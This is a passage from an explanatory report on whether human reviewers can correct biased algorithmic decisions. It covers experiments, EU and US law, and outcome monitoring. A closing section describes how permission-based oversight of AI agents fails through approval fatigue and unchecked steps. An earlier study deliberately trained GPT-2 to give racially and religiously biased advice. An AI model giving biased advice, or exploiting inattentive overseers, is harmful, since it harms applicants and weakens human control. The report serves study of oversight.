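Warnings worked best when people also had explanations, but decisions were about as unequal with both as with neither, because the warning mostly undid the inequality that the explanation had added. The warning's benefit is also uncertain. No group judged the second ten applications without a warning, so practice may account for part of the change.

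Some people were unmoved, and one wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". Others recognised that the model had penalised a women's college but still agreed with it or gave a neutral answer. Similarly, the recruiters and bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment who were warned about a discriminatory model followed it as often as others followed the fairer one.

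A warning about approval rates leaves the reviewer with the hardest part, picking which rejected women to approve. The bank could be more specific and tell officers that the model scores everyone in group B five points too low. An officer could then treat an applicant's 47 points as 52 and approve her. But a bank that knew this could add the five points itself. Warnings make more sense when an organisation rents a model it cannot change, which Goyal and colleagues also have in mind.

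### Showing the bias itself

Most explanations show why a model scored one person as it did. A *fairness explanation* shows how the model's performance differs between groups and which inputs contribute to the difference. Daish, Dix and colleagues designed one for parole decisions and tested it in an experiment, described in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026).

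A dashed line on their chart marks the model's overall bias. They measured this as the gap in positive predictive value, which here is the share of people the model would deny parole who do go on to reoffend:

S = PPV(majority group) − PPV(minority group).

Horizontal bars show how much each input contributes. To calculate a bar, a program shuffles one column of the data, such as prior offences, so that it no longer carries information about each person, and measures the gap again. It does this K times and takes the average:

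contribution of an input = S − (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_K) / K.

If the gap is 12 points, and it averages 5 points after shuffling prior offences, that input contributes 7 points.

The choice of metric matters because reviewers may try to correct whatever is labelled as bias on the chart. In the invented bank's equal-errors model, 54% of the experienced workers selected would repay, compared with 21% of the young workers selected. The chart would show a gap of 33 percentage points, although the model's error rates are equal for both groups. An officer who tried to close that gap would reject more young applicants and widen the gap in selection rates.

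Daish and colleagues recruited 48 people in the United States, half Black and half white, with equal numbers of men and women. Participants didn't need expertise. Each decided whether to grant parole under three conditions, in varying order: alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a fairness explanation. For each participant, the researchers measured how much accuracy differed between Black and white candidates, and between men and women, regardless of which group had the higher accuracy.

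The average gaps fell sharply, and Daish and colleagues conclude that fairness explanations reduced bias. But participants made a different number of decisions in each condition. The last row of the table gives the average gap that would arise by chance if people were unbiased and right 60% of the time, about as often as the participants were.

| Gap in accuracy, percentage points | Alone, 8 decisions | AI advice, 16 decisions | AI advice and fairness explanation, 32 decisions |
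|---|---|---|---|
| Between Black and white candidates | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Between men and women | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Expected by chance | 27 | 19 | 14 |

With eight decisions, a participant sees four candidates of each race, so one more mistake changes the accuracy for that race by 25 points, compared with about 6 points with 32 decisions. The gaps would therefore shrink with more decisions even if the explanations did nothing. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and found no significant effect from varying the number of decisions, but that result is hard to reconcile with this arithmetic. Changing the order of the conditions does not solve the problem, because the fairness explanation always came with 32 decisions.

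Other results are also hard to interpret. The share of parole denials that were correct rose from 45% when people worked alone to 63% with fairness explanations, while overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. Each participant made only eight decisions, so someone who denied parole once could have only 0% or 100% of their denials correct. Participants followed the AI about as often with the fairness explanation (57%) as without it (59%), and found the system harder to use with the explanation.

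The study could not have tested whether people correct a biased model, because it didn't use one. The recommendations were right half the time for every group, and the bias shown on the charts came from random numbers. A better test would use a model with a known bias, show its true fairness explanation to half the reviewers, and give everyone the same number of cases.

### Giving a flag instead of an instruction

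The wording of advice may matter more than the reasons given for it. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people to respond to eight invented calls to a crisis hotline. Each call concerned a man in a mental health emergency, and participants had to send either medical help or the police. The researchers told them to send the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. The researchers also randomly varied whether a call's summary described the man as Black or white, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

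Some participants got no AI advice. Others got advice from an unbiased language model or from one that the researchers had trained to suggest the police more often for Black and Muslim men. Training GPT-2 on 2,000 short sentences was enough to create the bias. The advice was either *prescriptive*, recommending an action such as calling for police help, or *descriptive*, only flagging a call for risk of violence or leaving it unflagged.

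Participants without AI showed no significant racial or religious bias. The table shows the results with the biased model. An odds ratio of 1 means that participants were equally likely to call the police for either group, and asterisks mark statistically significant results.

| Odds of calling the police | Clinicians: instruction | Clinicians: flag | Others: instruction | Others: flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
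| Black men compared with white men | 1.54* | 1.12 | 1.55* | 1.02 |
| Muslim men compared with men whose religion was not mentioned | 1.49* | 0.79 | 1.72* | 0.83 |

If clinicians would call the police for 40% of white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 means they would do so for about 51% of Black men in the same situation. With flags, no significant bias remained, but the estimate for clinicians judging Black men is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one from instructions.

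Flags may protect people from biased advice partly because they have less influence in general. An unbiased model's instruction to call the police multiplied the odds that clinicians would do so by 2.7, while its flag multiplied them by only 1.6. For the other participants, the unbiased flag had no detectable effect. An employer that switches to flags could therefore lose some of the benefit of good advice. However, clinicians responded to the unbiased model's flags and not to the biased model's. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have found the biased model's flags too frequent to be reasonable.

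A flag still reflects someone's decision about what deserves attention. *Owning Decisions* argues that descriptive systems in general leave the choice of action to a person but do not supply neutral information. If the bank replaced "reject" with "short credit history", its officers would be freer to disagree. But young applicants would get that flag more often than older ones, and no flag would show that an applicant had paid her rent on time for years.

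### Judging before seeing the advice

A reviewer who sees a recommendation first may look only for evidence that supports it. A system that uses *cognitive forcing* makes people think before they can accept its advice, usually by asking for their own answer first. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both doctors and lay people deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming a view.

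Judging first does not necessarily protect people from a faulty model, however. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 48 participants, whom they describe as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer first. The other half answered before seeing the AI's answer and could then change their own.

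The researchers told all participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. During the experiment, its accuracy fell from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60% on the next ten, 50% on the ten after that, and zero on the last ten. In the last ten, the picture of the heart sound also did not match the audio, which gave participants another reason to suspect a fault.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, participants who judged before seeing the AI's answer did worse than those who saw it first (52% against 65%). Their initial answers had not become significantly less accurate, so they were giving up correct answers for the AI's wrong ones. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned the AI's declining reliability without prompting, and 18 did when the researchers asked whether anything had changed.

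Schlicker and colleagues' tentative explanation is that people who judged first lost confidence in their own answers sooner than they lost trust in the AI. Each disagreement could have made them doubt the AI, but they may have blamed themselves because they had heard it was 96% accurate. Telling reviewers how well a model did in testing could therefore make its later faults harder to spot.

The trial was small, and the AI's collapse was more extreme than most real faults. The trial also tested errors rather than group bias, since the AI did not fail more often for one group of patients than for another. Judging first might work differently where reviewers have their own reasons to prefer someone, as the recruiters and bankers did after writing down their preferences. But if those preferences are prejudiced, keeping to them would not make decisions fairer.

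The bank could still use the method to measure how the scores affect the selection gap. Officers would record one decision before they see the score and another afterwards, and the bank would compare the gap before and after. Suppose the selection rate for young applicants is 4 percentage points lower than for other applicants before officers see the scores, and 9 points lower afterwards. The scores have then added 5 points to the gap, which the bank could not have learned from the final decisions alone.

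Showing people both sides is another way to make them think. For *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues gave 192 people difficult questions with two possible answers and let them discuss the questions with a language model that was right 75% of the time. Half first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made them more accurate on questions the model had got wrong, but not overall. Both results are possible because the model was right three times as often as it was wrong, so a gain of 9 percentage points on the questions it got wrong would be cancelled out by a loss of 3 points on the questions it got right.

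In a second experiment, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. The questions were not about social groups, but a bank could try the method by showing officers the best case for approving an applicant next to the best case for rejecting her, and measuring which decisions changed for each group.

### Training, bonuses and accountability

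Training should help reviewers by teaching them how models fail. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that researchers in Pakistan ran in the summer of 2025 with doctors who had already had such training. The trial compared doctors who received error-free advice from a language model with doctors who received advice containing errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, reports that wrong advice still misled these doctors despite their training in AI literacy. Because every doctor in the trial had been trained, it cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

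Training may do more to help people benefit from good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes recent work suggesting that doctors gain more from a language model when they also receive AI-literacy training. A course that only made people distrust AI would lose that gain. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) set a better goal in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, their trial of prompts for trained doctors. They aim to have doctors match their scrutiny of each recommendation to its accuracy. To test for that, a trainer has to include both correct and wrong advice.

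In the résumé-screening experiment, teaching people about their own prejudices with an implicit association test did not clearly protect them against biased advice. A bank might do better to train officers on its own past mistakes, using pairs of applications that the model scored differently because of age. Officers would learn what this bias looks like, and the bank could then test them on new pairs.

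In Beck and colleagues' study, offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of checkers had no consistent effect on how well checkers caught errors. Pay can also reward biased decisions. If the bank in the earlier example paid officers according to the share of approved applicants who repay, the officer biased against young people would earn the most, because the figures would leave out the reliable applicants he rejected.

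The effect of accountability also depends on what people have to answer for. Many employers ask reviewers to justify an override but not an acceptance, which makes accepting the easier choice. Participants in Beck and colleagues' study rejected fewer suggestions when each rejection meant extra work. The bank could instead ask officers to explain a random sample of all their decisions. It would need to check the reasons against the file, since the analysts who worked with Anthropic's agent often repeated the agent's arguments.

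Supervision may also help, but the evidence from Allegheny County's child-protection staff did not come from a randomised trial.

The table sets the evidence for each aid beside a verdict on its use against bias.

| Aid | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of a recommendation | Did not offset biased diagnoses in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment; shifted errors between genders in Schoeffer and colleagues; lowered women's approval rate in Goyal and colleagues | Unreliable, and can add bias |
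| Warning about a known bias | Made decisions fairer when added to explanations of a proxy, but no fairer than with neither aid, in Goyal and colleagues | Worth adding where explanations are already in use |
| Fairness explanation | Smaller gaps in Daish and colleagues, but chance alone would produce most of the fall | Unproven |
| Flag instead of an instruction | Removed most of the measured bias in Adam and colleagues, but good advice also lost influence | The most promising, but needs testing on real decisions |
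| Judging first | No protection from a failing AI in Schlicker and colleagues, who did not test group bias | Useful for measuring the effect of advice; unproven as a correction |
| Arguments for both answers | Helped when the model was wrong, with no overall gain, in Recchia and colleagues | Untested here against group bias |
| AI-literacy training | Trained doctors still followed wrong advice, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* | Not a safeguard by itself |
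| Bonus for accuracy | No consistent effect in Beck and colleagues' experiment | Weak, and harmful if the measure is biased |
| Accountability | Supervision in Allegheny County, not randomly assigned | Unclear; depends on what reviewers must justify |

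## What the law and organisations ask of human overseers

Most employers can choose how to train reviewers and what reasons to ask them to give, but the law imposes some duties. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States rewrote or postponed several of these duties in 2026.

### Article 22 and Article 14

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it needs to for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can contest the decision, give their own view and ask for a human to intervene.

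Adding a nominal reviewer may take a decision outside Article 22, but the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023. In a case about the German credit agency Schufa, it ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. Even without that ruling, the invented bank's rejections would probably fall under Article 22, because its officers see only the applicants the model selects. In May 2026 the European Parliament was still working on a separate proposal to amend data-protection law, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

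The EU's AI Act sets more detailed duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the provider, usually the developer, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing it must be able to:

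- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the article calls automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law may waive this rule for police, migration, border and asylum work. Article 26 also requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

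Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names. *Automation bias in the AI Act* objects that the duty to make overseers aware of it falls on providers, although over-reliance also depends on design and on where people work. A software company can put a warning on the screen, but the bank decides how many files an officer must finish in an hour. Awareness is also hard to enforce. An officer could have every ability on the list and not over-rely on the model, yet still override it whenever it favours a young applicant.

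The Act also sets no fairness metric, as *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out. An overseer who found the 9.3-point selection gap in the bank's equal-errors model could not tell from the Act whether the gap was a fault.

None of the Act's high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending. For AI in certain regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private bank that installed its model in November 2027 and never significantly changed its design could keep using it without ever having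 to meet Article 14.

The same regulation weakened a duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff had enough AI literacy, but now only have to take measures to support its development.

### Colorado and California

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, drops the earlier law's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination but keeps people's right to human review of adverse decisions that automated technology materially influenced.

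The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* requires organisations to explain the technology's role in plain language within 30 days after the decision. The person affected can then correct inaccurate data and request "meaningful human review", which the organisation must provide only as far as is commercially reasonable. According to Holland & Knight (2026), a review is meaningful if the reviewer has authority to change the decision, is trained for the task, considers the primary evidence and does not default to the system's output. The reviewer must also have access to information about the system's inputs, limitations and main factors.

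This list is more specific than Article 14, and its requirement to consider primary evidence fits what happened in Allegheny County, where child-protection staff caught faulty scores partly by reading the original records. But the list doesn't include a comparison with other applicants, so a reviewer could meet every condition and still not see that the model scores one group too low.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine noted in May that a lawsuit by the company xAI could delay it (*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The privacy group EPIC notes that many industries are exempt and that only the attorney general can enforce the law, so a rejected applicant cannot sue under it. The detailed rules were still in draft in October. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months to comply after the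 final rules are published (*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, 2026). The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first.

*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) notes that California's regulations on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's but have a very different threshold. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business is exempt if a person who understands the output also considers other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. Adding a capable reviewer can therefore exempt a business in California, while Colorado still covers the technology if it materially influences the result.

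### Green's case against relying on oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by a machine, some stressed that officials keep their discretion, and some required "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all three approaches assume people can tell good recommendations from bad ones and override the bad, which experiments suggest they generally cannot do.

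He thinks such policies can be worse than useless. A government that would hesitate to let a flawed algorithm decide alone may adopt it once a policy requires human oversight. If the algorithm then harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who approved its output.

Green therefore wants to shift the burden of proof to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one at all for that kind of decision and present evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review its case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

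The evidence offers considerable support for Green's premise, but the premise does not hold for everyone. Participants in the résumé-screening experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues followed most of the AI's racial bias, while Allegheny County's staff caught many wrong scores. If performance varies this much between workplaces, testing each arrangement makes more sense than assuming that oversight works or fails.

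Grimon and Mills's randomised trial of child-protection scores showed that such tests are possible. But a trial large enough to measure a system's overall effect can still be too small to settle its effect on a minority, as theirs was.

An agency should also test how its staff decide without the algorithm. If it must test only the new system, officials whose unaided decisions are more biased than the system's could continue as before. The proposal would need some changes to apply to private companies, because the public doesn't vote on software such as a bank's lending system.

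### What review offers besides accuracy

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Human oversight as means to achieve fairness in the European AI Act governance*, describe two reasons for human oversight that do not depend on reviewers being more accurate than the model. One is accountability, because a person can answer for a decision in a way that software cannot. The other is empathy. They give the example of a teacher who talks to a failing student, learns that the student has a learning disability or is caring for siblings, and offers a different form of assessment. Teodorescu and colleagues add human dignity and legitimacy to the values oversight can promote.

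Another reason for human oversight is that it can help people contest decisions. An applicant rejected by a bank may be able to correct a mistake about her if she can speak to an officer. She could also object to how the bank treated her, which matters even if the officer upholds the refusal.

Appeals would also let the invented bank's officers review cases they never see at present. Its equal-errors model rejects 600 experienced workers and 60 young ones who would have repaid. Suppose half of these experienced workers appeal but only a quarter of the young ones, and officers decide every appeal correctly. The bank then approves 300 more experienced workers and 15 more young ones, which raises the true positive rate from 70% for both groups to 85% for experienced workers and 77.5% for young ones. Both groups benefit, but appeals create a gap of 7.5 points between them. A bank that offers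 appeals therefore needs to check who uses them.

If managers give an officer four minutes per file and no information about the model's faults, holding the officer accountable protects the managers. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the AI Act only partly supports the aims they describe, because it lacks provisions on organisation-wide oversight and on how long oversight should last. Reviewers may also empathise more easily with people whose lives resemble their own. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, German professionals favoured German applicants.

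These are good reasons to give people access to a human who can change a decision, but they don't show that the model is fair enough to use, which Green wants agencies to prove.

### Why public approval is a poor test

People tend to see a machine's decisions as less fair than a human judge's. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, tested whether combining the two would change this. In two experiments, 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who had consulted an algorithm's recommendation.

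The mixed procedure closed the gap in perceived fairness, even when the human barely scrutinised the recommendation. It closed the gap completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals.

This could count in favour of keeping a judge involved, because courts depend on public acceptance. But if people are equally satisfied with a careful review and a token one, their satisfaction doesn't show that the review works. Chen and colleagues warn that nominal oversight could legitimise a seriously flawed algorithm. Green shares this worry, and critics who accuse organisations of humanwashing make the same point. An organisation that surveyed its customers might find no reason to pay for anything better than a token review. The overall result could also hide doubts among a group with particular reason to worry about biased courts.

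### Checks that do not depend on one reviewer

Reviewers who notice a discriminatory result might still not challenge it. In interviews and workshops after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, recruiters and bankers told Gaudeul and colleagues that they saw their role as representing their employer. They put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. Only 13 professionals took part, all volunteers, so this stage cannot show how common these attitudes are. Where reviewers follow company guidelines, the company has to include fairness in them, for instance by writing its chosen fairness criterion into the lending rules.

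Gaudeul and colleagues recommend replacing reliance on individuals with a system of oversight that includes *outcome monitoring*. The bank would regularly compare selection rates across groups, along with error rates where it knows them, which requires records of protected attributes. Age is usually easy to record, but EU law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion and health. The Digital Omnibus extended an exception to deployers, who may now process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers of high-risk systems will also have to monitor them after sale, and the law firm Steptoe reports that the European Commission must publish guidance on this by September 2027.

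*Logging overrides* shows whether the model or the staff produced a gap. Suppose the bank's log for one month looks like this:

| | Experienced | Young |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 200 |
| Selected by the model | 260 (43.3%) | 68 (34%) |
| Then rejected by an officer | 26 (10% of those selected) | 17 (25% of those selected) |
| Finally approved | 234 (39%) | 51 (25.5%) |

The officers widened the selection gap from 9.3 points to 13.5, and chance alone would produce such different override rates less than 1% of the time. That doesn't prove prejudice, because a smaller share of the young workers this model selects would repay, so officers with perfect judgement would also reject them more often. The bank can use the log to decide where to look, but somebody then has to read the files.

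A *second review* can do this. The bank could mix all 43 overridden files with files that the first officer approved, remove the applicants' ages and the earlier decisions, and give the files to another officer. If the second officer would approve most of the rejected young applicants but few of the rejected experienced ones, the first officer would need to explain the difference.

The second person must work independently. Suppose a face-recognition system produces 100 false matches, and each of two checkers would catch 70 of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, nine get past both. If the second checker also misses two-thirds of the 30 that the first missed, 20 get past both. Article 14's requirement that two people confirm a match "separately" helps, but both may still struggle with the same kinds of faces.

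Reviewers also need *authority and time to disagree*. Reading 328 selected files for 20 minutes each takes about 109 hours a month, compared with 22 hours at four minutes each. Authority is harder to measure than time, but the bank could compare how managers treat officers who override often and officers who rarely do. If those who override often have to write long justifications or miss out on bonuses, they have little authority in practice, even if the rules allow them to override.

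### General-purpose models and agents

All these checks are easier when a model produces a score or a yes-or-no answer. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that general-purpose models, which attempt any task someone can describe in words, remove this advantage. Their main example is policing. A force that builds a tool to predict reoffending has to define the task, collect labelled data and measure errors, which it can then break down by ethnicity. An officer who asks a chatbot to summarise a witness statement or prioritise a report about a child at risk does none of this. The chatbot gives no error rate to break down, and the reasons it offers, though fluent, may not reflect how it reached its answer.

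Bias in free text can sometimes be disaggregated, although Relins and Birks say it cannot. Hofmann and colleagues used matched texts to find dialect bias in language models, and a police force could submit pairs of statements that differ only in the witness's ethnicity. But the force would need a new test for each task, and staff can invent tasks much faster than anyone can test them. Relins and Birks recommend using simpler, purpose-built tools where possible, and pausing operational use of general-purpose models in policing until there is adequate evidence about them.

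A summary is especially hard to review because the reader cannot see what is missing. If a model reports that a child's father has been in prison but omits that this was ten years ago, a caseworker would notice only by opening the original file, which uses up the time the summary saved. The law may not treat such a tool as a decision system. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* excludes tools that an individual uses solely to summarise, organise or draft information for human review of administrative processing. How much this exempts will depend on how the attorney general and the courts interpret "solely" and "administrative processing".

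AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves, can also produce more work than a person can check. Suppose an agent processes 2,000 mortgage applications overnight and takes ten steps on each, such as looking up an employer or deciding which documents to request. An officer who spends one minute on each step can check 420 of the 20,000 steps in seven hours, or about 2%. The officer may never see an unfair step, such as asking young applicants for more documents, and might think it reasonable if they did.

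Many agents ask for permission before they act, but Mitchell and colleagues describe how people who approve one request after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop reading closely. Even experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming an agent will follow its plan. Over time, people who rarely do the work themselves also lose the skills they need to judge it. Developers may then use the careless approvals as training data, so the next agent learns to repeat actions nobody properly checked.

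Mitchell and colleagues recommend interrupting overseers at important moments instead of at every step, rotating them, teaching them to recognise fatigue, and having them keep up their professional skills. These proposals draw on decades of automation research, but organisations still need to test whether the measures improve oversight of agents.

For the bank, the important moments would include any rejection and any request that could make an applicant give up. The bank could also keep comparing approval rates by age, which takes no longer when an agent makes the decisions. But the cause of a gap would be harder to find than with a scoring model, because the agent may follow different steps for each application.
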